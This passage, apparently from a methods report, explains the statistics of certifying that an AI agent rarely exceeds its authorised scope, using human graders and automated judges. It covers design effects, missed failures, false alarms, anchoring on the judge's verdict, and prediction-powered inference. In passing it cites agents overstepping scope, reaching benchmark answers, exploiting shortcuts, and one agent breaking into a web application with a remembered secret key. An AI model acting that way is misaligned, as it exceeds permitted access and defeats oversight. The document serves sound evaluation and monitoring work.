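Runs that resemble each other don't affect a certificate that covers only the records, because the random draw makes the calculation exact however the failures are grouped. But if the certificate covers the system, the evaluator needs to know how many different situations the records came from.

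### The design effect

Suppose a developer writes 30 scenarios and runs the agent ten times on each. Some scenarios tempt the agent to exceed its scope and others never do, so the developer learns less from running one scenario ten times than from running ten scenarios once each.

The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variance in grades that comes from differences between scenarios:

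ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between scenarios and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same scenario. At ρ = 1, all runs of a scenario get the same grade. At ρ = 0, they resemble each other no more than runs of different scenarios do.

With m runs per scenario, each transcript has m − 1 companions from the same scenario, and each companion adds ρ to the variance of the observed failure rate, relative to independent draws. The variance is therefore larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

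design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of transcripts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten runs of each of 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 transcripts are equivalent to about 55 independent ones. Increasing the runs to a hundred per scenario would raise the effective sample size only to 59. It can't exceed 60, the number of scenarios divided by the correlation, however many runs are added.

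The same reasoning applies to the 20,000 records. If they come from 2,000 tasks with ten runs each, a random sample of 299 contains on average about 20 pairs of runs from the same task, and at a correlation of 0.5 the sample is equivalent to about 280 independent transcripts. With 100 tasks and 200 runs each, a sample of the same size is equivalent to only about 120 at that correlation.

### How strong the dependence is in practice

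Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced this correction to language model evaluation. He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger unseen population, and does not assume that related questions, such as several about one text passage, are independent. His clustered standard error starts from the usual variance and adds, for every pair of questions in the same group, the product of their scores' deviations from the average. If a model tends to get grouped questions right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

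Miller compared the two calculations on results from Anthropic's models. The last column shows the number of questions divided by the design effect, which is the square of his ratio.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered error relative to the usual one | Approximate effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,000 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 700 |
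| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,900 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but carries less information. *evalci* (2026), a software library that computes clustered errors, cites Miller's threefold gap as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly. But that gap comes from different questions about the same passage, so it doesn't show how similar repeated runs of the same item are.

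Mustahsan and colleagues measured the correlation between runs of the same question directly, with 64 runs per question for most models. On GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and tool use, it ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES it ranged from about 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups. Ten runs of a question give as much information as 2.7 independent runs at the lowest GAIA correlation and 1.3 at the highest. Small pilots gave higher correlations. With two runs per question, the estimate for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions was 0.428 instead of 0.304. This error is on the safe side for planning because it makes the effective sample look smaller than it is.

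Runs that share the same agent settings can also form a group. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeated runs of the same configuration, leaving roughly 46% for differences between configurations, such as how much information or time the agent had. If users can change these settings, a thousand runs under the defaults provide little evidence about how the agent behaves under other settings.

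All these measurements concern success at a task. Exceeding the authorised scope is much rarer and may not have the same correlation. The correlation may be lower if the agent slips at random, or close to 1 if one type of request always causes the violation. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of the second kind, from a search for transcripts in which an agent could see the answers. Human graders marked every transcript from the easy version of one benchmark, CORE-Bench, as a potential violation, because each task gave the agent access to all the code. They found very few violations in the other benchmarks of that development set.

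### More scenarios or more runs

For a fixed number of transcripts, new scenarios are the better purchase. With k scenarios and B transcripts in total, Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the average score as

σ_b² / k + σ_w² / B

When B is fixed, only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the transcripts, and it shrinks as k grows. In their example of 400 transcripts, 100 scenarios with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten scenarios with 40 runs each. They assume a variance ratio of five, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, higher than any they measured. At a correlation of 0.5, the reduction would still be 65%.

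Running each scenario more than once makes sense if new scenarios take a long time to write. If writing a scenario takes time t_s and grading one run takes t_r, the most precise estimate for a given amount of time comes from about √((t_s / t_r) × (1 − ρ) / ρ) runs per scenario, where ρ is the correlation between grades for runs of the same scenario. If a scenario takes 90 minutes to write, a run takes ten minutes to grade and the correlation is 0.5, the formula gives three runs per scenario.

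Repeated runs also make sense if the certificate covers a fixed list of scenarios, such as one prescribed by a regulator. Differences between scenarios then add no uncertainty, because the evaluator has run every scenario. If 30 prescribed scenarios have an average failure rate of 1% or more, ten independent runs of each will all be clean at most 4.9% of the time, so 300 clean transcripts certify with 95% confidence that the average for the list is below 1%. This requires a fresh environment for each run, as in the experiments of Mahmud and colleagues, where nothing carried over from one run to the next.

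On a fixed list, the evaluator can give extra runs to the tasks with the least stable results. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of agents that control robots, runs the 23 most variable of its 42 tasks on four layouts each and the other 19 on one. The overall score varies less over these 111 episodes than over the 126 episodes needed to run every task three times. *JustRUA* recommends the smaller set for comparing designs, but not as a substitute for the full evaluation. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a coding benchmark five times and found that 16 of 32 test points gave the same result every time, so most of the instability was in the other half.

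Repeating a fixed test does not show how the result would change with new tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 transcripts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found that the success rate from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. That spread comes from the runs alone, and the choice of tasks adds to it. The spread remained even at a temperature of zero, the setting that minimises randomness in the model's choice of words. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions. For a certificate, the agent should run with the settings that users will have.

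Mohl and colleagues assume independent transcripts when they calculate sample sizes. They write that this assumption may make confidence intervals too wide when a benchmark's tasks are highly correlated, for example because its developers generated them from a formula. That can be true when the claim covers only a fixed list of tasks. When the claim covers further tasks of the same kind, Miller's results suggest that the intervals would be too narrow, so the evaluator would issue too many false certificates.

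### Counting scenarios when no run fails

The design effect corrects a variance, but a zero-failure certificate depends on the probability of a completely clean sample, and the correlation alone does not determine that probability. Consider two agents that both fail in 1% of runs with a correlation of about 0.5:

- One agent meets a troublesome scenario one time in 50 and then fails in half its runs. Thirty random scenarios with ten runs each come out clean 55% of the time.
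- The other always fails in one scenario out of 200 and fails in about 0.5% of runs everywhere else. The same test comes out clean 19% of the time.

The effective sample size of 55 would imply 58% for both. A sample without failures also can't be used to estimate the correlation, because every grade is the same. Miller's clustered standard error is then zero, and so is the width of the textbook interval.

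A cautious evaluator therefore counts scenarios. The way to certify the agent below 1% is to draw 299 scenarios at random from the population and grade one run of each. The probability of a false certificate is then at most 5% whatever the correlation, because each graded run is an independent draw. Further runs of the same scenarios keep the guarantee as long as every run must be clean, but they cost more grades and make a good agent more likely to be refused. For 300 clean transcripts from 30 randomly drawn scenarios, the choice of unit changes the result almost tenfold:

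| What the evaluator counts | Number | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, as if independent | 300 | 0.99% |
| Effective sample size at a correlation of 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| Scenarios | 30 | 9.5% |

Scenarios can come in groups, such as tasks from one code repository or one customer. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) reports that on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software issues from several repositories, a test with 75% of the tasks settled enough comparisons between agents if it included at least one task from every repository. Setting a proportional minimum for each repository did not settle enough comparisons.

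The sample size is the number of units drawn independently from the population. If the developer draws 299 tasks at random from a complete list of tasks across all its customers, each task counts. If it first picks 50 customers at random and then takes several tasks from each, it has 50 units, and finding no failures supports only the claim that the average failure rate across such customers is below 5.8%.

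## How human grading errors change the number

The counts so far are right only if every grade is correct. People who grade long agent transcripts overlook some real failures, which makes false certificates more common, and mark some acceptable transcripts as failures, which denies good systems certificates. A larger sample makes up for the overlooked failures, but under the zero-failure rule it also makes it more likely that a good system will be rejected because of a grading mistake.

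### Missed failures

If an agent fails in a share t of its runs and the graders notice a share s of real failures (their sensitivity), a randomly drawn transcript is a failure that they notice with probability t × s. The zero-failure rule then becomes

(1 − t·s)ⁿ ≤ α

The evaluator multiplies the threshold by the sensitivity and calculates the sample size as before. At a 1% threshold and a sensitivity of 0.8, the product is 0.8% and the sample rises from 299 transcripts to 373. The last column below gives the risk for an evaluator who ignores grading errors and grades only 299.

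| Sensitivity | Clean transcripts for a 5% threshold | Clean transcripts for a 1% threshold | Risk of a false certificate at 1% with 299 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 59 | 299 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 66 | 332 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 74 | 373 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 119 | 598 | 22% |
| 0.2 | 299 | 1,497 | 55% |

The correction adds grading time but doesn't reduce power. Graders with a sensitivity of 0.8 would notice failures in 0.2% of the coding agent's transcripts, so they would have a 47% chance of finding no failures in 373 transcripts, the same chance that perfect graders would have with 299. Plans that allow some failures also need proportionally more transcripts, so the plan that allows three needs about 967 instead of 773.

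Veterinary epidemiologists make the same correction when a country wants to show that a disease is rare, because laboratory tests miss some infected animals. The formulas for this purpose in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* all allow for imperfect sensitivity. In *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) checked a national survey for a tapeworm against a 1% limit at 95% confidence. With an assumed sensitivity of 0.78, the survey needed 383 samples. EFSA doubted the assumed sensitivity and recalculated with a worst case of 0.76, which gave 393. The country had collected 696, so it passed either way.

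A sensitivity measured under favourable conditions can be too high. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* gives the sensitivity of a blood test for the cattle disease as 83% in experiments but 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later field trials found 75–80%, and the planners used 80%, which required 106 herds at a 3.5% limit. At 59%, they would have needed 144. An evaluator who tests graders on planted failures risks overestimating their sensitivity too, because planted failures may be easier to spot than the agent's own.

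### False alarms

Suppose the graders notice every real failure but wrongly mark 1% of acceptable transcripts as failures. A system that never fails would then pass a 299-transcript zero-failure test with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. With 913 transcripts, it would pass about one time in 10,000. False alarms can't cause a false certificate under this rule, because they only add to the failure count, but they can make the certificate practically unobtainable. In a study of salmonella in poultry, *Salmonella spp. transmission in a vertically integrated poultry operation*, the researchers had the same problem. At a 1% limit and the lowest test sensitivity they considered, they could calculate a sample size only by assuming that the test gave no false positives.

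The evaluator could instead expect a certain number of false alarms and allow for them. If the true failure rate is r and the false positive rate is f, graders mark a share

q = r·s + (1 − r)·f

of all transcripts. With s = 0.8 and f = 1%, they mark 1.79% of transcripts from an agent at the threshold and 1.20% from the agent in the example. Telling these two rates apart at 95% confidence and 80% power takes about 2,730 transcripts, with up to 37 marks allowed. With perfect grading, 773 transcripts are enough.

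This plan also depends on knowing f precisely. If the graders' false positive rate is actually 0.5%, an agent at the threshold produces fewer marks than the evaluator expects, so it passes about 65% of the time rather than the 5% the evaluator believes. If the rate is 1.5%, the agent in the example passes only about 10% of the time. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* sets the number of positive tests a region may have and still count as free of pork tapeworm. It warns that allowing for too many false positives can lead officials to declare an infected region free, while allowing for too few can lead them to deny that status to a region that deserves it.

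### What a second review can repair

A remedy that takes less work is to have a second person check every transcript that the first grader marks as a failure. Suppose this reviewer, who knows which passage to look at, confirms 95% of real failures and rejects 95% of false alarms. The false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.05%. Sensitivity also falls, from 0.8 to 0.76, because the reviewer wrongly clears a few real failures, so the evaluator needs 393 clean transcripts instead of 373. A faultless system passes 82% of the time instead of 2%. The second reviewer reads only about five transcripts.

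This review can't recover failures that the first grader missed, because nobody looks at those transcripts again. To find them, a second person would have to read the whole sample. If two graders each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and miss failures independently, together they catch 96%, and the required sample falls from 373 transcripts to 311. But that takes 622 readings, compared with 373 for a single grader. Two graders also tend to miss the same failures. If the agent oversteps its scope through a script whose contents the log doesn't show, a second reading is unlikely to help, and the graders' agreement will make their sensitivity look higher than it is.

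A second review also lets an evaluator who wants the certificate explain away the one failure that would prevent it. The second reviewer should therefore not know the first grade or how many transcripts in the sample were marked as failures. The evaluator can arrange this by mixing some unmarked transcripts in with the marked ones.

### Sensitivity in a study of agent transcripts

Mohl and colleagues, two of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, published a test of automated transcript analysis in July 2026. They looked for flaws in benchmarks for AI agents, which is a different target from an agent's own misconduct, but they faced the same problem of finding rare events in long records. They built automated judges, which they call scanners, for four types of flaw:

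- Ground truth access: the agent can reach the answer without doing the task.
- Tool failure: a broken tool or environment makes the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.
- Answer format ambiguity: unclear instructions lead the benchmark to reject correct work.
- Guessing vulnerability: the agent can succeed by guessing.

Five reviewers graded transcripts from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no evidence of a flaw, a 1 meant potential evidence, a 2 meant a clear flaw that did not directly affect the benchmark's validity, and a 3 meant a clear flaw that changed whether agents passed. Grades of 2 and 3 counted as violations. The reviewers graded 770 transcripts while the team developed the scanners and 742 to test them. Both numbers are sums over the four flaw types, so a transcript checked for two types would count twice.

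Mohl and colleagues calculate their sample sizes with the corrected zero-failure rule. With a 5% limit and an assumed sensitivity of 0.8 for people and 0.5 for scanners, they need at least about 75 human-graded or 120 scanner-graded transcripts without a violation. They also assume that people check every flag, so that no false alarms remain. Without that check, they note, the false positive rate would set the lowest limit anyone could certify.

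One set of figures in their appendix is wrong. For a 2.5% limit, the appendix lists 99 transcripts at perfect sensitivity and 199 at a sensitivity of 0.5, which are the correct figures for a 3% limit. The formula gives 119 and 239 for a 2.5% limit. An evaluator who certified a 2.5% limit on 199 transcripts at a sensitivity of 0.5 would run an 8% risk of a false certificate instead of 5%.

Estimating sensitivity takes more work, because only real failures provide information about it. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 100 verified violations would be enough to estimate a scanner's sensitivity to within ten percentage points. If one transcript in ten contains a violation, people must screen about 1,000 to find that many. To save effort, the researchers over-sampled transcripts that the scanners had flagged and reweighted the results, but they still verified fewer than 100 violations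 in each category: 62 for ground truth access, 20 for answer format, 19 for guessing and 10 for tool failure. The developer of the coding agent could not reach 100 even by checking all 20,000 transcripts, because they contain only 50 failures.

Measured sensitivities for a single scanner ranged from 0.17, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tool failure, to 0.93, for GPT-5.4 on guessing. At a 1% threshold, a sensitivity of 0.17 would require 1,761 clean transcripts, and 0.93 would require 321. Uncertainty in the sensitivity estimates also substantially changes the number required. For GPT-5.4 on tool failure, the estimate was 0.74 with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00, which corresponds to between 299 and 712 transcripts.

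The study did not measure the human graders' sensitivity. Mohl and colleagues treated human grades as correct when they scored the scanners, and they acknowledge that the graders may have missed violations in long transcripts full of code. The sensitivity of 0.8 for human graders is therefore a planning assumption. An evaluator who uses it to certify a system should check it on the behaviour being certified, or use a lower figure.

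### Graders who see the judge's verdict

The reviewers graded the development set without seeing the scanners' output. They could see it when grading the test set, which may have pulled their grades towards the scanners' verdicts. Agreement between people and scanners, measured by a weighted kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was higher on the test set in seven of eight comparisons. For GPT-5.4 on answer format, it rose from 0.19 on the development set to 0.74 on the test set. Agreement would normally be higher on the development set, because the team had tuned the scanners on it. But the two sets came from partly different benchmarks, so the rise doesn't prove that the scanners' output swayed the reviewers.

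Seeing a model's suggested labels can greatly change the labels people choose. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled excerpts from community conversations by theme. In the main comparison, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The overlap with GPT-4's labels was 40% when people worked unaided, and between 81% and 87% when other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, depending on how the interface presented them. The suggestions did not save time, but they made the workers more confident.

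The suggestions also changed how accurate the model appeared and how common the things it was labelling appeared. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds, rose from 0.47 against unaided labels to 0.79 against assisted ones. The label for people who based vaccine decisions on data appeared four times in the unaided results and 19 times in the assisted ones. Schroeder and colleagues caution that they chose a subjective task and that experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers.

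A grader who sees that the judge has passed a transcript may read it less critically and miss the same failures the judge missed, which lowers the real sensitivity below the value in the calculation. The evaluator should hide the judge's verdict until the grader has recorded a grade. Hiding it permanently would waste information, because Mohl and colleagues report that their reviewers could hardly have found some of the flaws without help. One solution is to show graders the verdict after their first grade and let them add failures, but require a second review before they remove any.

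### More transcripts or more graders

An evaluator with a fixed budget can have one person grade many transcripts or several people grade fewer. The table compares four plans at a 1% threshold and 95% confidence. Each grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 1%. Graders make errors independently, and second reviewers perform as described earlier.

| Plan | Transcripts | Total grades | Power at a true rate of 0.25% |
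|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, no failures allowed | 373 | 373 | 1% |
| One grader and second review of marks, no failures allowed | 393 | about 400 | 39% |
| Majority of three graders, no failures allowed | 333 | 999 | 43% |
| One grader and second review of marks, three failures allowed | 1,018 | about 1,030 | 77% |

Having three people grade every transcript is barely better than a second review of the marked transcripts, but it takes two and a half times as many grades. Using the same effort to grade more transcripts nearly doubles the statistical power.

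Research on benchmarks seems to support the opposite advice. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a study by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, which found that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. The full paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), simulated human ratings from real datasets on subjects such as toxic comments and chatbot safety. The researchers created two artificial models, one slightly worse than the other, and looked for the combinations of items and raters that would reliably reveal the difference. They tested budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with one to 500 raters per item. About 1,000 ratings could be enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters, often with more than ten raters per item.

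The best balance between more items and more raters per item depends on what the ratings are for. To measure how often a model matches the majority vote, Korn and Welty recommend more items, because extra raters rarely change the most common answer. To capture the range of opinion, more raters per item are necessary, because a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split have the same majority. A certificate normally needs a single yes-or-no grade for each transcript, so it is closer to the first case.

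The number of ratings needed and the best number of raters per item also depend on the dataset. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), took into account that one person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. For social media comments rated in batches, this raised the number of ratings needed for majority-vote accuracy from 500 to 2,500, though one rater per comment was still best. For a set of chatbot conversations, the same measure required 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation.

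Such habits also affect certificates. Suppose half the graders have a sensitivity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, for an average of 0.8. If the evaluator assigns transcripts at random, 373 clean transcripts are enough. If one of the weaker graders reads the whole sample, the risk of a false certificate rises to about 9%.

### When competent graders disagree

Sensitivity and false positive rate are defined against a true grade, and in some tasks graders nearly always agree on what that grade is. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, two specialists using criteria written for each case agreed on 210 of 216 transcripts. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for fabricated values in long transcripts of cooperating agents, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.398. This correction is essential when failures are rare, because a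 grader who marked all 20,000 transcripts in the example as acceptable would agree with a perfect grader 99.75% of the time.

Some disagreements come from mistakes, which graders can settle by rereading the log. Others come from an incomplete definition. In the Hindustan Times, Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because the citizen would miss the deadline. If the instructions had mentioned only accuracy, both reviewers would have passed it, and their agreement would have hidden the problem. An evaluator who finds such a gap in a pilot sample can rewrite the definition before drawing the certification sample.

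The definition of failure can change the failure rate a great deal. In the development set of Mohl and colleagues, reviewers gave 32 of 298 transcripts (11%) a grade of 2 or 3 for ground truth access. Including potential violations would raise the count to 63 (21%). In one borderline case from the test set, an agent broke into a web application with a secret key it apparently remembered from its training data. The grader gave the transcript a 1, unsure whether this was a violation or a fair use of public knowledge.

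Graders may also agree on the definition and the facts but differ about what is acceptable. The evaluator then has to decide whose judgement defines a failure. Suppose every qualified grader would mark 0.5% of an agent's transcripts as failures, and 30% of graders would mark the same further 2%. The failure rate is 0.5% by majority opinion, which is below the 1% threshold. If one randomly chosen grader judges each transcript, the rate is 1.1% on average. If an objection from any grader makes a transcript a failure, the rate is 2.5%. A certificate for this agent is meaningful only if it states which rule applies, for example that a majority of security engineers using a given rubric would mark fewer than 1% of transcripts as failures.

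A certificate may need many graders per transcript only if it defines a failure as a transcript that most graders would fail. If 30% of graders would fail a transcript, a panel of three wrongly fails it 22% of the time and a panel of eleven 8% of the time. The evaluator needs a panel only for transcripts that the first grader marks as failures or finds unclear. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents exploit shortcuts, let its human graders answer "unclear" and left those cases out when it scored its automated judges. For a certificate, the evaluator should instead send unclear cases to the panel and count any that remain unresolved as failures, as with unreadable logs.

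## Correcting an automated judge with a small graded sample

The judge has scored all 20,000 transcripts, but people can grade only some of them. An evaluator can combine the two kinds of grade in two main ways. The first is to use the graded sample to estimate the error in the judge's average, then subtract it. The second is to use the sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, then work out which failure rate would produce the observed number of flags.

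### Why raw judge scores cannot support a certificate

Counting the judge's flags as failures would deny the agent in the example a certificate it deserves. A judge that misses failures causes the more dangerous error. Suppose another agent fails in 300 of its 20,000 runs, or 1.5%, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The judge flags 150 of the failures and about 20 acceptable transcripts, or 0.85% of all transcripts. The exact 95% upper bound for 170 flags is about 0.97%, so an evaluator who counted flags as failures would wrongly certify that the agent's failure rate is below 1%. Scoring more transcripts would narrow the interval around 0.85% but would not correct the error.

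High agreement between the judge and human graders does not rule this out. The judge of the 1.5% agent gives the correct verdict on more than 99% of transcripts. Arawjo simulated experiments in which researchers run statistical tests directly on judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when humans and the judge agreed almost perfectly. Some risk also remained for yes-or-no scores. In one demonstration with a real judge, the result was spurious even though the researchers combined several judges, held back a validation set and had two people score a random subset. These experiments compared conditions and did not test a threshold, but the cause is the same, because a measure of agreement counts the judge's errors without showing whether they raise or lower the result.

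### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to combine a few trusted measurements with many machine predictions. For a failure rate, it works as follows:

1. The judge scores every transcript, 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and the evaluator takes the average. In the example this is 2%.
2. People grade a random sample of the transcripts.
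3. For each graded transcript, the evaluator subtracts the judge's score from the human grade. The result is 0 if they agree, −1 for a false alarm and +1 for a missed failure.
4. The evaluator averages these differences and adds the result to the judge's average from step 1.

The average difference is the correction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier. If people graded all 20,000 transcripts, they would find 10 missed failures and 360 false alarms. The average difference would be (10 − 360) / 20,000, or −1.75 percentage points. Adding that to the judge's 2% gives the true rate of 0.25%.

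A random sample gives a correction that is sometimes too large and sometimes too small, but right on average. In formal terms, the estimate is

judge's average over all transcripts + human average in the sample − judge's average in the sample

Over many random samples, the judge's average in the sample equals its average over all transcripts, so the two judge terms cancel. That leaves the human average, which equals the true failure rate. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the terms cancel however accurate the judge is. For example, if the judge flagged every transcript, both judge terms would be 1, and the estimate would be exactly the human average.

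Angelopoulos and colleagues average the judge's scores over the ungraded transcripts only, which makes little difference when there are many of them. Their 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96·√(σ_d² / n + σ_J² / N)

where n is the number of graded transcripts, N the number of ungraded ones, σ_d² the variance of the differences between human and judge, and σ_J² the variance of the judge's scores. With thousands of ungraded transcripts, the second term is small, and the precision depends mainly on how much the differences vary. For a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, the evaluator replaces 1.96 with 1.645.

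The cancellation requires a random sample, so an evaluator who prefers to grade flagged transcripts must correct for their higher chance of selection. The developer must also finalize the judge without using the graded sample. If the developer rewrites the judge's instructions until it makes no mistakes on that sample, every difference is zero, the correction disappears, and the estimate is the raw flag rate again. Feng and colleagues advise choosing the judge on a separate validation set or, if that is impossible, using a stricter test that accounts for the number of judges tried.

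### Tuning the weight given to the judge

With a weak judge, the correction can add more noise than the extra transcripts remove. In the example, the judge raises 360 false alarms across records that contain only 50 failures, so the differences between human and judge grades have about seven times the variance of the human grades. With 1,000 graded transcripts, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for the human grades alone.

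Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (judge's average over all transcripts − judge's average in the sample)

At λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 the formula reduces to the original method. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, because the difference in brackets is zero on average. The most precise estimate comes from setting the weight to the covariance between human grades and judge scores, divided by the variance of the judge's scores. The evaluator estimates both quantities from the graded sample.

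Suppose people grade 1,000 randomly drawn transcripts from the example and find three failures. The judge flagged 24 of the 1,000, including two of the three failures.

- The human average is 0.3%. The judge's average is 2.4% in the sample and 2.0% over all transcripts.
- With a weight of 1, the estimate is 0.3 + (2.0 − 2.4), or −0.1%, which is impossible for a failure rate.
- The covariance is the share of transcripts that both marked as failures, minus the product of the two averages: 0.002 − 0.003 × 0.024 = 0.00193.
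- The variance of the judge's scores is 0.024 × 0.976 = 0.0234.
- The weight is therefore 0.00193 / 0.0234, or about 0.08.
- The tuned estimate is 0.3 + 0.08 × (2.0 − 2.4), or about 0.27%.

The automated judge flagged a slightly higher share of the sample than of all the records. This suggests that the sample also has a slightly higher share of failures, so the correction lowers the estimate. The change is small because most flags are false alarms.

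With the best weight, the standard error in the example is 0.15 points, barely better than the 0.16 for human grades alone. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation for this judge is about 0.08.

### Rare failures and the large-sample guarantee

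Both methods usually rely on the normal approximation, so their stated confidence levels are guaranteed only as the samples become large. Angelopoulos and colleagues claim in *PPI++* that the tuned method is valid wherever the classical interval is valid. The classical interval and the tuned method both become unreliable when failures are rare.

If the graded sample contains no failures, the covariance between the human and judge grades is zero, which makes the tuned weight, the estimate and its standard error zero too. Under Feng and colleagues' formula for the resulting failure-rate test, a sample with no failures passes however small it is. An agent that fails in exactly 1% of its runs has a 37% chance of producing 100 transcripts with no failures, so a tuned test on 100 graded transcripts would wrongly certify it at least 37% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The software's minimum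 of 15 items, which also applies to human grades, helps little, because 15 transcripts from the same agent contain no failures 86% of the time. Arawjo finds that the tuned weight is unstable when there are few human grades and proposes a version that pulls it towards a more stable target.

The untuned method does not have this problem, because false alarms keep its standard error above zero, but it has little power. With 299 graded transcripts and no missed failures, it would certify the agent in the example only if the sample contained at least eight false alarms, when about five are expected. The estimate would then be well below zero. This happens in about 16% of samples, while the zero-failure rule certifies the same agent 47% of the time.

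Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a version of the original method that holds at any sample size. The evaluator divides the allowed error between a bound on the correction and a bound on the judge's average, then combines the two. Any bound valid for small samples will do, but some are very wide. With Hoeffding's inequality, a 1% certificate would require about 60,000 graded transcripts even if the estimate were exactly zero. That is four times as many as with human grades alone, because the difference between a human grade and the judge's can range from −1 to +1, while a human grade ranges from 0 to 1. A bound that used the variance would require fewer transcripts.

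### Working back from the judge's error rates

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating its sensitivity or its false positive rate. The alternative is to estimate both and solve for the failure rate. The equation for the share of transcripts that human graders mark also gives the judge's flag rate q, with s and f now standing for the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate:

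q = r·s + (1 − r)·f

Solving it for the true failure rate r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.0200 − 0.0180) / (0.8 − 0.0180), or 0.25%. The numerator subtracts the flags expected from false alarms alone, and dividing by the denominator scales up the rest to allow for missed failures.

The correction is exact if the evaluator knows s and f, but small errors in f can greatly change the answer. The table shows the failure rate an evaluator would calculate from the example's 2% flag rate under different assumptions about the judge.

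| Believed sensitivity | Believed false positive rate | Calculated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.8% (correct) | 0.25% |
| 0.6 | 1.8% | 0.34% |
| 0.8 | 1.0% | 1.27% |
| 0.8 | 1.5% | 0.64% |
| 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.13% |

A large error in sensitivity changes the result by less than 0.1 percentage points, while an error of 0.3 points in the false positive rate more than doubles the result or makes it negative. For small errors, an error in the false positive rate changes the result (1 − r) / r times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, or 399 times as much in the example. Estimating the false positive rate to within 0.3 points at 95% confidence would take about 7,600 graded acceptable transcripts, whereas the evaluator could certify the agent with 773 human grades and no judge.

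The evaluator can take s and f from an earlier study of the judge, which isn't possible with prediction-powered inference. This saves grading but assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new transcripts. If a new version of the agent oversteps its scope in subtler ways, the judge may catch a smaller share of failures than before, which would make the calculated failure rate too low.

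### The "Noisy but Valid" test

The Rogan–Gladen formula gives an estimate but no decision rule. Feng and colleagues turn the same equation into a test for certification. Instead of converting the flag rate into a failure rate, they convert the threshold t into a flag rate:

t′ = f + (s − f)·t

If the judge has the rates in the example, an agent at the 1% threshold would produce flags on 2.59% of its transcripts. The evaluator can certify the agent if the judge flags clearly less than that. People first grade a random sample, which the judge also scores, and the evaluator estimates s and f from it. The judge then scores a separate, larger set. The certificate requires a flag rate on this larger set below the cut-off

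c = t′ − 1.645·√( t′(1 − t′)/N + t²·s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ )

where n₁ is the number of failures in the graded sample, n₀ the number of acceptable transcripts in it, and N the number of transcripts in the larger set. The first term under the root allows for chance in the flag rate, and the other two allow for uncertainty in the estimates of sensitivity and false positive rate. An evaluator who grades fewer transcripts gets a lower cut-off, which is harder to pass.

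If the evaluator knew s and f exactly, only the first term would remain, the cut-off would be 2.40%, and the agent would pass with its 2% flag rate. Feng and colleagues call this ideal case the oracle, and they call the loss of power from estimating the rates the "oracle gap".

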